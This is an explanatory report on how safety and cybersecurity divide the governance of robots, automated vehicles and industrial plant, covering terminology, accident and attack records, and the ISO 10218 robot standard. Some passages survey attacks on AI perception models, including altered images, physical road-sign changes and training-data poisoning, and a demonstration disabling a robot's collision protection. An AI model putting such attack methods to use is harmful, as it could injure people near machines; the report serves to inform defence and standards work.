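# Physical safety and cybersecurity in the governance of AI systems that act in the physical world

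## What is the difference between safety and security when AI controls a machine?

Factory robots, automated vehicles and software-run industrial plant can all injure people, and artificial intelligence (AI) now helps control how such machines move. Engineers and lawmakers divide the work of preventing those injuries between two fields, safety and security. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment, and safety standards mostly address unintended harm. *Security*, called cybersecurity when it concerns computers, is the protection of a system and its data against unauthorised or malicious action.

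Safety and security developed as separate fields. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993), a survey of how engineers build systems that must not fail badly, traces safety engineering to the analysis of hazards in dangerous equipment. Computer security began with keeping secrets. The two fields still have separate specialists and mostly separate standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 10218 on the safety of industrial robots and ISO 21448 on hazards that arise when a road vehicle's design cannot cope with a situation. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 62443 on the security of industrial control systems. The choice of standard largely determines who looks for dangers before someone is hurt and what they look for.

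### One injury, four causes

Picture a welding cell in a factory. A robot arm stands between a spot-welding machine and a hand-over area, and an operator sits outside the cell and exchanges work pieces through that area. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, use a cell of this kind as their example. Suppose in addition that a low barrier closes one side of it, that a distance sensor and a camera cover the floor, and that an AI vision model picks out people in the camera's pictures. The controller slows the arm when someone comes near and holds it below a stored speed limit at all times. One afternoon the arm swings round and breaks a worker's wrist. Any of these could be the reason:

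- (a) The distance sensor had failed.
- (b) The vision model did not recognise the worker, who was crouching.
- (c) The worker had reached over the barrier to free a jammed part.
- (d) An intruder on the factory network had raised the speed limit.

The same fracture needs very different remedies depending on its cause. If the sensor was at fault, a maintenance engineer can replace it or add a second one. If the vision model missed a posture, its developer has to find out which others it misses. If a worker reached over the barrier, someone should probably ask why parts jam so often, as well as whether the barrier is high enough. If an intruder changed the speed limit, a network specialist must find out how they got in, and nobody should trust the controller's other settings until then.

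*An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes a demonstration on a commercial mobile robot in which an intruder could remotely disable the functions that stop the robot before a collision.

### Harm, hazard, risk, threat and vulnerability

*Harm* is injury to people or damage to property or the environment, such as the broken wrist. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as the moving arm. Gleirscher and colleagues split the cause of an accident into the machine's part, which they call the hazard, and the surroundings' part, which they call an environmental condition. Here, the hazard is the arm moving toward the shared area, the environmental condition is the operator heading there too, and an injury requires both.

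Distinguishing the hazard from the accident is useful because a designer usually controls only the machine's part in an accident. Rushby illustrates this with air traffic control. The accident to avoid is a mid-air collision, but that also depends on whether the pilots are alert and skilful, which the control system cannot govern. Its designers therefore try to prevent a hazard they can control, such as two aircraft coming closer than two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Similarly, the designer of the welding cell cannot control the worker's hand, so the hazard to control is an arm moving fast while a person is near.

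*Risk* measures how much a hazard matters. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the common guide for committees that write safety standards, treats risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), a paper on translating "safety" and "security" into Chinese, reports that the guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Read literally, this definition covers all four explanations because it doesn't mention causes, and an intruder's meddling can break a wrist just as a dead sensor can. Safety has a narrower scope in practice because the standards and methods that engineers have built on the definition concentrate on failures, design limits, human error and foreseeable misuse.

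In security, a *threat* is a possible malicious or unauthorised action against a system, in this case someone altering the speed limit. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat can exploit, such as a default password that nobody changed. IEC 62443 applies these ideas to factories and plants. It covers the companies that own the equipment, the integrators who assemble it and the suppliers who make it, and it organises protection around zones (groups of equipment with similar needs) and the conduits that connect them. Office computing has an older definition, which Zhao takes from the standard ISO/IEC 27000, that information security means preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. By that definition, the intruder has damaged the integrity of one number, and any injury to the wrist is outside its scope.

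Schnieder, Schnieder and Stander (2017), in *Railway Safety and Security*, drew the safety terms of Guide 51 and a set of security terms as two chains of causation, and found that the chains have the same structure. The resemblance is weaker when risk has to be quantified. Gleirscher and colleagues describe the traditional safety calculation as likelihood multiplied by severity. This works well for the failed sensor. If sensors of one type fail once in a million operating hours, a factory that runs a hundred of them for 5,000 hours a year can expect a failure about every two years, and can decide whether that is acceptable. The security calculation that Gleirscher and colleagues give multiplies threat and access by a wider set of losses, including business impact and confidentiality.

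Whether probability belongs in the security calculation is disputed. *The Notion of Security Risk*, a book chapter on the vocabulary of the standards, says that it does not. The chapter describes a vulnerability as a mechanism that lets software enter a state from which it makes the system behave harmfully. Whether the software enters that state depends on whether somebody finds the mechanism and wants to use it, and that person can use it on every robot of the same model in one night. Past failure rates are therefore a poor guide. Security engineers still have to rank their problems, and the terms for threat and access in Gleirscher and colleagues' formula partly fill the role that likelihood has in the safety version. The result is still closer to a judgement about people than to a measured rate.

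### Drawing the line by intent or by direction

Most writers distinguish safety from security by intent. *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022), a paper on terminology in information technology, describes the fundamental difference as the presence or absence of an intelligent and malicious adversary, who can act outside the limits the designers considered. An intruder, unlike a failing sensor, may choose the worst moment to act.

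The worker who reached over the barrier did so deliberately, so "intent" is too loose a term to separate safety from security. *The Conceptual and Scientific Demarcation of Security in Contrast to Safety* (Jore, 2019) points out that safety research also covers intentional acts, and proposes distinguishing malicious from non-malicious acts instead. The worker meant no harm, so the case falls under safety. Engineers call such an act reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use the maker did not intend but can predict from ordinary human behaviour.

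Malice does not always separate security problems from safety problems. Suppose a shift leader borrows a colleague's password and raises a machine's speed limit to meet a quota. The shift leader wishes nobody any harm, but the act is unauthorised, so a security engineer's access controls ought to stop it. Investigators may also be unable to establish intent, because a changed number in a controller looks the same whether a technician mistyped it or an intruder chose it.

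The other way to distinguish safety from security is by the direction of harm. Safety concerns what the system does to its surroundings, and security concerns what the surroundings do to the system. Zhao credits this formulation to Bloomfield and Rushby and calls it illuminating but incomplete. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, draw the same distinction in terms of an asset, an undesired event and an agent. In safety, the assets are people, animals or the environment, the event is harm to them, and the agent is the system. In security, the asset is something like information, the event is unauthorised access or influence, and the agent is an attacker.

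The two tests agree about the sensor, the vision model and the worker at the barrier. They disagree about the intruder, because the test of malice classifies the whole event while the test of direction classifies each step within it. Under the test of direction, the intruder's action on the robot is a matter of security, and the robot's striking the worker is a matter of safety. The difference is clearer in two other cases. Rushby describes transient faults, in which a cosmic ray or an electromagnetic disturbance briefly upsets a device and may corrupt its data. Such a fault could alter the stored speed limit just as the intruder did, but without malice. An authorised operator could also deliberately drive the arm at a colleague without tampering with anything.

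| What happened | Sorted by malice | Sorted by direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fails | Safety | Safety |
| Vision model misses a crouching worker | Safety | Safety |
| Worker reaches over the barrier | Safety | Safety |
| Intruder raises the speed limit | Security | Security for the change, safety for the blow |
| Cosmic ray alters the speed limit | Safety | Security for the change, safety for the blow |
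| Authorised operator drives the arm at a colleague | Security | Safety |

One of the earliest analyses of the two words, by Burns, McDermid and Dobson (1992), used neither test. As Gleirscher and Kugele report, it assigned absolute harm to safety and relative harm to security. A broken wrist is an absolute harm because the worker is worse off whatever happens to anyone else. The theft of a welding program is a relative harm because the owner loses mainly through what a competitor gains. This distinction suits trade secrets and state secrets well. For a machine that can hit people, however, it puts every row of the table under safety, which accounts for the injury but not for the intruder.

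*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) instead keeps both distinctions. It classifies risks by whether their cause is malicious or accidental and by the direction of the harm, and it adds the case of a system that harms itself. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet used these categories to compare the definitions in use in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications, without prescribing a single correct meaning, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. An engineer from one industry who promises "security" to a customer from another may therefore promise the wrong thing without realizing it.

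For machines that can injure people, malice is the more useful test for deciding who should investigate, because finding an adversary takes different skills from finding a worn part. Direction is more useful for design because it shows that the intruder's attack passes through the robot's safety arrangements before it reaches the worker, so a designer has two places to stop it.

### Languages with one word for both

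English has separate words for safety and security, but many languages use one word for both. Spiekermann lists German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet*. Chinese *anquan* also covers both, and Zhao notes that it appears in the established Chinese terms for functional safety (the part of safety that depends on control and protective systems working correctly) and for cybersecurity.

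Readers can often tell from context which meaning of *anquan* applies, but Zhao argues that forms, checklists and indexes cannot record the difference without a separate word for each meaning. The paper's example is an automated vehicle whose maker claims to have dealt with every hazardous scenario it identified. An attacker could secretly install a software update that changes the threshold at which the vehicle's perception system reacts. If the review documents call this an *anquan* problem, reviewers may check only whether the list of hazards is complete and not ask for a threat analysis. Zhao proposes using *anbao*, a word familiar from guarding and protection, for security, without changing the official names of laws and standards. Zhao argues from examples and does not measure how often reviewers make this mistake.

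### What a learned model changes

Even before AI, a machine could do exactly what its designers specified and still hurt someone. Rushby therefore distinguishes reliability from safety, since a system that reliably follows a wrong specification can be unsafe. He cites a study by Lutz of faults that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of 197 faults that could have had significant or catastrophic effects on the missions, three were coding errors and the other 194 were in the specifications of functions and interfaces.

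Those specifications at least existed, and someone could read them and find the mistake. A vision model that detects people has no equivalent, because nobody can write down what a crouching person looks like from every angle, in every kind of overall, half hidden behind a pallet. The developer instead collects pictures and trains a model that gives the right answers for most of them. A tester can check the model against more pictures, but there is no complete statement of correct behaviour to check it against. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) that systems which generalise poorly beyond their training create and increase risk, and it asks for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. That is sensible advice, but it is still hard to tell whether a test set represents those conditions.

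The older techniques also become somewhat less effective. One of Rushby's examples is a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor when measurements exceed their limits. A careful programmer marks every measurement as dangerous at the start and clears each one only after checking it, so that if the program stalls, the reactor shuts down. The welding cell can use the same idea to guard against the failed sensor, by allowing movement only when it receives a valid signal. This does little for the crouching worker, because the vision model has not stalled and sends a valid signal that the floor is clear.

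Rushby concluded that no feasible amount of testing could confirm the extremely low failure rates needed from the most critical conventional software, so confidence had to come largely from examining the design and how people developed it. A learned model's design includes a very large set of numbers that no engineer chose individually, so examining it gives less confidence than examining conventional software.

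*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which draws on decades of experience with software in dangerous equipment, argues that choices about the model or algorithm cannot by themselves make an AI system safe. Hazard analysis also has to cover the context of use, the people the system affects and the institutions around it. In the welding cell, designers might therefore choose an arm too light and slow to break a wrist, even if the camera gives a wrong reading.

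Learned behaviour also makes it harder to tell afterwards whether an accident had a safety or a security cause. Zhao observes that a perception system can create a safety risk through its own limits, without any hardware fault, and a security risk when someone poisons its data. If an attacker had planted misleading pictures in the training set, the arm would have struck the crouching worker in the same way, and investigators might well have attributed the accident to an ordinary limit of the model.

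### How a voluntary standard gains force

Committees of experts agree on standards such as ISO 10218 and IEC 62443, which are not legally binding by themselves. Legislators can give them legal force by referring to them. In the European Union, a manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has cited for this purpose, gains a legal presumption that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer who doesn't follow the standard must show compliance by other means, which is usually slower and more expensive.

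A law can also set a general duty and leave the details open. Menon and Vidalis explain that in Britain, those responsible for a system must reduce its safety risk to "as low as reasonably practicable". A recognised standard is useful evidence of what other competent firms find practicable. Menon and Vidalis add that cybersecurity operates in a very different regulatory setting, so a firm that has met its safety duty cannot assume it has also dealt with intruders.

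Contracts can make a standard binding without legislation. A car maker that buys welding robots can write ISO 10218 into the purchase agreement, and a supplier that then ignores the standard is in breach of contract. Insurers can make similar demands.

Certification lets a buyer check compliance. An assessor examines the product, or the organisation behind it, and issues a certificate if the evidence is sufficient. Gleirscher and colleagues describe a structured argument, backed by evidence, as a fundamental part of the process. Engineers call this argument a safety case or a security case, depending on its subject. The certificate covers only the risks that the argument addresses. Zhu and colleagues observed in 2021 that the rules on robot safety were very strict but did not yet require security measures, although an attacker could reach many of the required safety functions remotely. A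 robot could therefore meet those rules in full even if an attacker could switch off its emergency stop.

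## How often have accidents and attacks involving such machines hurt people?

Accidents with robots have killed at least 41 workers in the United States, and crashes of automated and partly automated cars have also killed people. The best-known attacks on comparable machines have released sewage, shut down a petrochemical plant and led to the recall of 1.4 million cars, but investigators have not reported an injury from any of them. This contrast is a fair account of the past but a weaker guide to the future, because accidents and attacks become public in different ways and one attacker can reach many machines at once.

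### Deaths and injuries around workplace robots

The main American figure comes from *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), a National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) study that found 41 deaths involving robots in the national census of fatal work injuries. In 32 of them, the robot hit the worker while moving under its own power. In 24, someone was maintaining the robot, most often to clear a jam, clean a sensor or trace a fault. In a case NIOSH investigated earlier, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was pulling debris from it.

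Many of these deaths resemble the case of the worker who reached over the barrier in the welding cell. People went close to a machine that still had power, usually to get it working again. Layne recommends keeping people out of guarded areas and, during maintenance, cutting the power completely and locking the switch off. Most of the machines appear to have been traditional industrial robots, so the count is weak evidence about robots that rely on learned models.

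Deaths barely rose, from 19 in the first 13 years to 22 in the last 13, while the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot therefore probably fell, although worldwide installations are a rough stand-in for the number of Americans who work near robots.

Even counts of deaths differ. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* cites an earlier NIOSH figure of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, which is more deaths in a shorter period than Layne found. The census has no separate code for robots, so researchers have to search short written descriptions for words such as "robot" and then judge each case. Layne excluded cases where the word described only the victim's usual job. Different search terms and definitions probably account for much of the gap.

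Injuries are far more common than deaths, and most are minor. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, or about 54 a year. About 85% involved only medical care and no more than seven days off work. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as back strain from loading parts, so a robot did not necessarily hit the worker. Annual claims fell by 51% over the two decades. The true total is higher because the state insurer covers only about two-thirds of Ohio's workers, and some employers insure themselves.

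Suresh and colleagues also cite a national count of 77 robot incidents between 2015 and 2022. That count comes from the severe injury reports that employers must file with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. Ohio alone has that many claims in about a year and a half, mainly because claims can cover much less serious injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of the OSHA reports, recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single limb, measures to prevent finger amputations, and fuller descriptions of incidents.

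*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

### The Uber death and the Cruise dragging case

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

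Nothing in the car had broken. Engineers call this kind of cause a *functional insufficiency*, a limit in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even when every part works. The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, because she had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision. Arizona suspended Uber's tests. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

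In the second case, on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her as well. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, which is normally a sensible precaution after a crash. This dragged her about 20 feet and worsened her injuries, which were serious but not fatal.

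California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had withheld the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, later fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

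### Automated vehicles in 2025 and 2026

Since 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required named companies to report certain crashes. It distinguishes automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving within set conditions, from driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person stays alert. A company must report a crash if either kind of system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash met a threshold for harm. That threshold is lower for automated driving, where sufficient property damage alone meets it. For driver assistance, someone must have died or gone to hospital, an air bag must have opened, or the car must have hit a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian.

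Wiacek (2026) analysed 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025 in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*. Among ordinary passenger vehicles, reported crashes rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, with another 434 in the first half of 2025. The number of robotaxis grew quickly over the same years, so the rise does not show that they became more dangerous. In about 60% of crashes with the system engaged, the automated vehicle was standing still. In 97% of rear-end crashes, the other vehicle hit the automated one. This suggests the automated vehicle was often not the main cause, although a robotaxi that stops in traffic can contribute to a collision without hitting anything.

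Calculating a crash rate requires knowing the miles driven, which NHTSA does not require companies to report. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its own mileage. In September 2026 it reported 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo estimates the difference in injury crashes at 841. These figures imply that its cars were in roughly 185 injury crashes, or about one every 1.5 million miles, compared with a little over 1,000 expected for human drivers.

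Waymo chose the method, so the result should be treated with caution. But the company publishes its data and methods for others to check, and a fair amount of error in the human figure would not account for an 82% difference. The greater limitation is that Waymo describes its human benchmarks as those for surface streets, while its most serious trouble with regulators in 2026 concerned freeways.

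*Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported a recall in June after Waymo cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that its cars hit nothing there. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reported that the company then stopped freeway rides in every market.

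Waymo filed two more recalls later that month, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871. When Waymo announced the recalls, it was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem.

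Waymo's December 2025 software recall may not have stopped its cars from driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

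All of these are design limits, and regulators acted on them before anyone was hurt. Two of NHTSA's 2026 files on Tesla also concern possible harm. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. The petition is supported by three links to video footage, and the file lists no crashes. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opens an audit of how Tesla certified that a car with no steering wheel or brake pedal meets federal safety standards.

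In a third Tesla case, a Model 3 ran into a house in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) says that the car was reportedly using driver assistance, and that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes involving such systems since 2016. Opening an investigation does not establish the cause. A driver may have overridden the system, or the system may have failed to detect the end of the road, and the two would need quite different remedies.

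"Involved" is also an imprecise word. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas after, according to police, a car struck him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. The Cruise case began in a similar way. A count of deaths in crashes involving robotaxis could include this one even if no robotaxi software could have prevented it.

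### Attacks on plants, cars and robots

The record of attacks mixes events with demonstrations and predictions. The table separates them for six well-known cases.

| Case | Harm that occurred | Harm that researchers demonstrated | Harm inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy sewage system, Australia, 2000 | About 800,000 litres of raw sewage in parks and waterways; dead wildlife | None | Illness among people exposed to the sewage |
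| Jeep Cherokee, United States, 2015 | None | Loss of power on a highway; loss of brakes at low speed | Crashes across a large fleet |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Two emergency shutdowns of plant | None | Explosion or toxic release |
| Bremanger dam, Norway, 2025 | Unwanted release of water for four hours | None | Flooding, if the target had been a larger dam |
| Energy sites, Poland, 2025 | Damaged control equipment; lost remote contact with sites | None | Loss of heating for almost half a million customers |
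| Unitree robots, 2025 | None | Full control of a robot's software | Injuries to bystanders; spread from robot to robot |

The Maroochy attacker was Vitek Boden, who had worked for the contractor that installed the sewage system's radio controls and had then failed to get a job with the local council. Over about two months he sent false commands to the pumping stations. Engineers at first looked for faults in the new equipment. A court sentenced him to two years in prison in 2001. The attack involved neither AI nor a foreign government, and it is one of the clearest examples of an attack on control equipment that physically damaged the surrounding area.

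In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took over a Jeep through a weakness in its connected entertainment system, while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving. Fiat Chrysler knew of no injuries, but within days it recalled 1.4 million vehicles, the first car recall over a cybersecurity weakness. NHTSA used its ordinary power over safety defects to open an inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

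Intruders placed malicious software called Triton in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant. These controllers are separate from the equipment that runs the process, and they shut the process down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The intruders seem to have triggered shutdowns by mistake while trying to gain control. The controllers brought the plant to a safe stop, so nobody was hurt. Had the intruders succeeded, they could have disabled the protection and left the plant running, and a later fault or second attack might then have caused an explosion. The United States imposed sanctions on a Russian research institute over the attack in 2020 and later charged one of its employees.

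Attackers also struck working plants in 2025. In April someone opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, Norway, and the head of the Norwegian security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. The river could carry the extra water, and nobody was injured. In late December attackers struck about 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large plant that supplies heat and electricity. CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer attacks, said the aim was purely destructive. Electricity production continued, and the attackers failed to interrupt the heating. Neither case depended on AI in the equipment, but AI-run plants use the same kinds of valves and controllers.

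Recent evidence on commercial robots consists mostly of weaknesses that researchers found before anyone is known to have used them for harm. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in four-legged and humanoid robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company. A nearby attacker could take complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others within wireless range. Unitree said it had fixed most of the flaws. The researchers did not show a robot hurting anyone. A humanoid under hostile control could knock a person over, but the severity of any injury would depend on the robot's strength and speed and on whether anyone could reach the off switch.

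There are even fewer records of attacks on the AI models themselves outside the laboratory. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 500 papers on attacks and defences for AI systems that sense and act in the physical world, and lists collisions, unsafe movements and injury among the possible consequences. Its summary of attacks on camera-based perception contains 29 methods, of which 15 alter digital images and 14 alter something in the physical scene, such as a road sign. It lists real-world data as the test material for only four of the 29, and most of the others used standard image collections or simulators.

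These experiments show that the models have exploitable weaknesses, including some that an attacker could plant during training, but not how often an attack would injure someone on a real road. A car may have other sensors whose readings conflict with the altered image, or it may pass the sign too quickly for the error to matter. Zhu and colleagues described a demonstration that came closer to causing an injury, in which an intruder could disable a commercial mobile robot's collision protection, its last safeguard against hitting someone.

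### Why the counts cannot be compared directly

The figure of 41 robot deaths comes from a national census of fatal work injuries. No equivalent census exists for attacks, so the lack of recorded deaths from them does not show that security deserves little attention. Duties to report a cyberattack vary by country and industry, and a company that has found an intruder may have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Security researchers have the opposite incentive, since a dramatic demonstration brings attention. The number of actual attacks is therefore lower than the number of published weaknesses, and probably higher than the number of publicly confirmed attacks.

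Accident figures also have gaps. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) describes NHTSA's order as the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Most cars with driver assistance are privately owned, and their makers may never learn that the system was on during a crash. The same crash can also appear more than once, because companies that hold different information about it may each have to report it.

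Accident records may list an attack as an ordinary fault. The people who examined the Saudi plant's first shutdown, in June 2017, treated it as an equipment problem. Investigators found the malicious software only after a second shutdown in August. Maroochy's engineers had made the same assumption 17 years earlier. NHTSA accepts early crash reports with missing information, and a company must update them if it learns more but does not have to investigate further. There is no good way to estimate how many such reports involve undetected attacks, and there may be none.

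The most important difference between accidents and attacks is how many machines one cause can affect at once. A worn sensor usually affects one machine at a time. Every vehicle with the same software shares the same design limits, which is why Waymo's recalls cover thousands of cars, but each car fails only when it meets a situation such as a closed lane or a school bus. An attacker does not have to wait for that situation and may be able to act on many machines at once. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, who had been trying to steer his own DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a games controller, found that he could reach around 7,000 others in people's homes. A vacuum cleaner is unlikely to injure anyone, but the same kind of security mistake in a fleet of cars would be far more serious. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target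 the credentials, cloud services and update channels that control such machines, each of which can serve many machines.

The lack of recorded casualties is only limited reassurance, because one attack could injure many people. If an attacker had used the Jeep weakness on all 1.4 million recalled vehicles, and one in a thousand had crashed and injured one person, 1,400 people would have been hurt. That is more than all the robot claims that Suresh and colleagues found in Ohio over 20 years. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and an attack on that scale would have been difficult, since many of the cars would have been parked and Miller and Valasek were specialists who had spent a long time on the problem. Shared connections also help defenders. The mobile network that linked the Jeeps to the internet blocked the researchers' route to all of them before most owners had installed the corrected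 software.

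## How does the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 divide the work?

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. It gives some duties to the robot's manufacturer and others to the integrator, the company that builds the robot into a working cell. Unlike the rules that Zhu and colleagues described in 2021, the 2025 edition also requires security measures, but only as far as an attack could affect safety. Other standards cover most of the detailed security work.

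### Part 1 for the maker, Part 2 for the integrator

Part 1 covers the robot alone, meaning the arm, its controller and the equipment for programming it. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) treats the robot as partly completed machinery, since it has no tool and no task yet. Part 2 covers what the integrator adds. A *robot application* includes the tool on the end of the arm, the work pieces, the program and any supporting machinery. A *robot cell* is one or more applications together with their safeguards. The integrator needs separate rules because the same kind of job can carry very different risks. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, gives the example of a robot handling either a hot metal bolt or a box of paper tissues.

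For the same reason, neither part uses the popular term "collaborative robot". An arm that can safely work beside people becomes unsafe if someone fits a knife to it, so the committee treats collaboration as a property of the application.

The integrator should give the factory an instruction handbook with the cell. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of the standard and finds that the list of topics for this handbook grew from 10 to 23. The handbook must now describe each *safety function*, a control function whose failure would raise the risk of injury, and give its reliability and response time. It must also explain the cell's security features, such as firewalls, and the updates the user must install.

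Some factories buy a robot and build the cell themselves. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025), who chaired the committee's working group, warns that these factories may wrongly assume Part 2 does not apply to them, and explains that its duties apply to whoever does the integration. ISO 10218 has no separate part for the everyday use of a finished cell. According to New Equipment Digest, the American version was due to gain one.

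The four possible causes of the broken wrist in the welding cell fall under different clauses:

| Cause | Main provisions | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor fails | Reliability of safety functions (Part 1, 5.3; Part 2, 5.5) | Maker for built-in functions, integrator for added sensors |
| Vision model misses a crouching worker | Risk assessment and validation (Part 2, clauses 4 and 6) | Integrator |
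| Worker reaches over the barrier | Foreseeable misuse and safeguards (Part 2, clauses 4 and 5.8) | Integrator |
| Intruder raises the speed limit | Cybersecurity (Part 1, 5.1.16; Part 2, 5.2.16) | Maker, integrator and user |

The standard is least specific about the vision model. *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, from the German occupational-safety body KAN, mentions control systems with artificial intelligence among the reasons robots have spread to new uses. Yet neither part of the standard has a clause heading on AI or machine learning. An integrator who uses a learned model to detect people has to work out from general requirements how to show that it detects them well enough.

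### Risk assessment under ISO 12100

Both parts require a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety. The older edition of ISO 10218 contained its own instructions for the assessment. Hartmann and colleagues found that the new edition leaves the method almost entirely to ISO 12100 and focuses on what is specific to robots. If the two standards conflict, ISO 10218 takes precedence because it covers a specific type of machine.

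The integrator of the welding cell would first set out the cell's limits: what it is for, how much space it needs, who will use it and how they might misuse it. The integrator would then identify the hazards in every task. Part 2 now lists 22 tasks to consider instead of 10, and the additions include commissioning, software integration and disposal. For each hazard, the integrator would estimate how badly it could injure someone and how likely that is. The likelihood depends on how often people are near the arm, how often the arm might move dangerously and whether people could get out of the way.

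If the risk is too high, the integrator follows the order that ISO 12100 sets for reducing it. The integrator first tries to remove the hazard by design, for example by moving the hand-over area out of the arm's reach. If that is impractical, the integrator adds a safeguard, such as a fence or a sensor that stops the arm. Warnings and instructions come last because they depend on people following them. The integrator reassesses the cell after each change, since a new safeguard can create its own hazards.

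This method suits the failed sensor and the worker who reached over the barrier, but it is less suited to the intruder because ISO 12100 has no step for working out what an adversary wants or can do.

### Robot classes and reliability

Many safeguards depend on electronics, so the standard has to specify how reliable those electronics must be. ISO 13849 grades safety functions by *performance level* (PL), from PL a (lowest) to PL e (highest). IEC 62061, a parallel standard for machinery, grades them by *safety integrity level* (SIL). Both scales are based largely on how often, on average, a function may fail dangerously.

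The 2025 edition sets the required grade according to a new division of robots into two classes. A Class I robot must meet three limits, as Hartmann and colleagues report:

- The moving parts of the arm have a mass of no more than 10 kg.
- The arm can exert a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag.
- It moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second.

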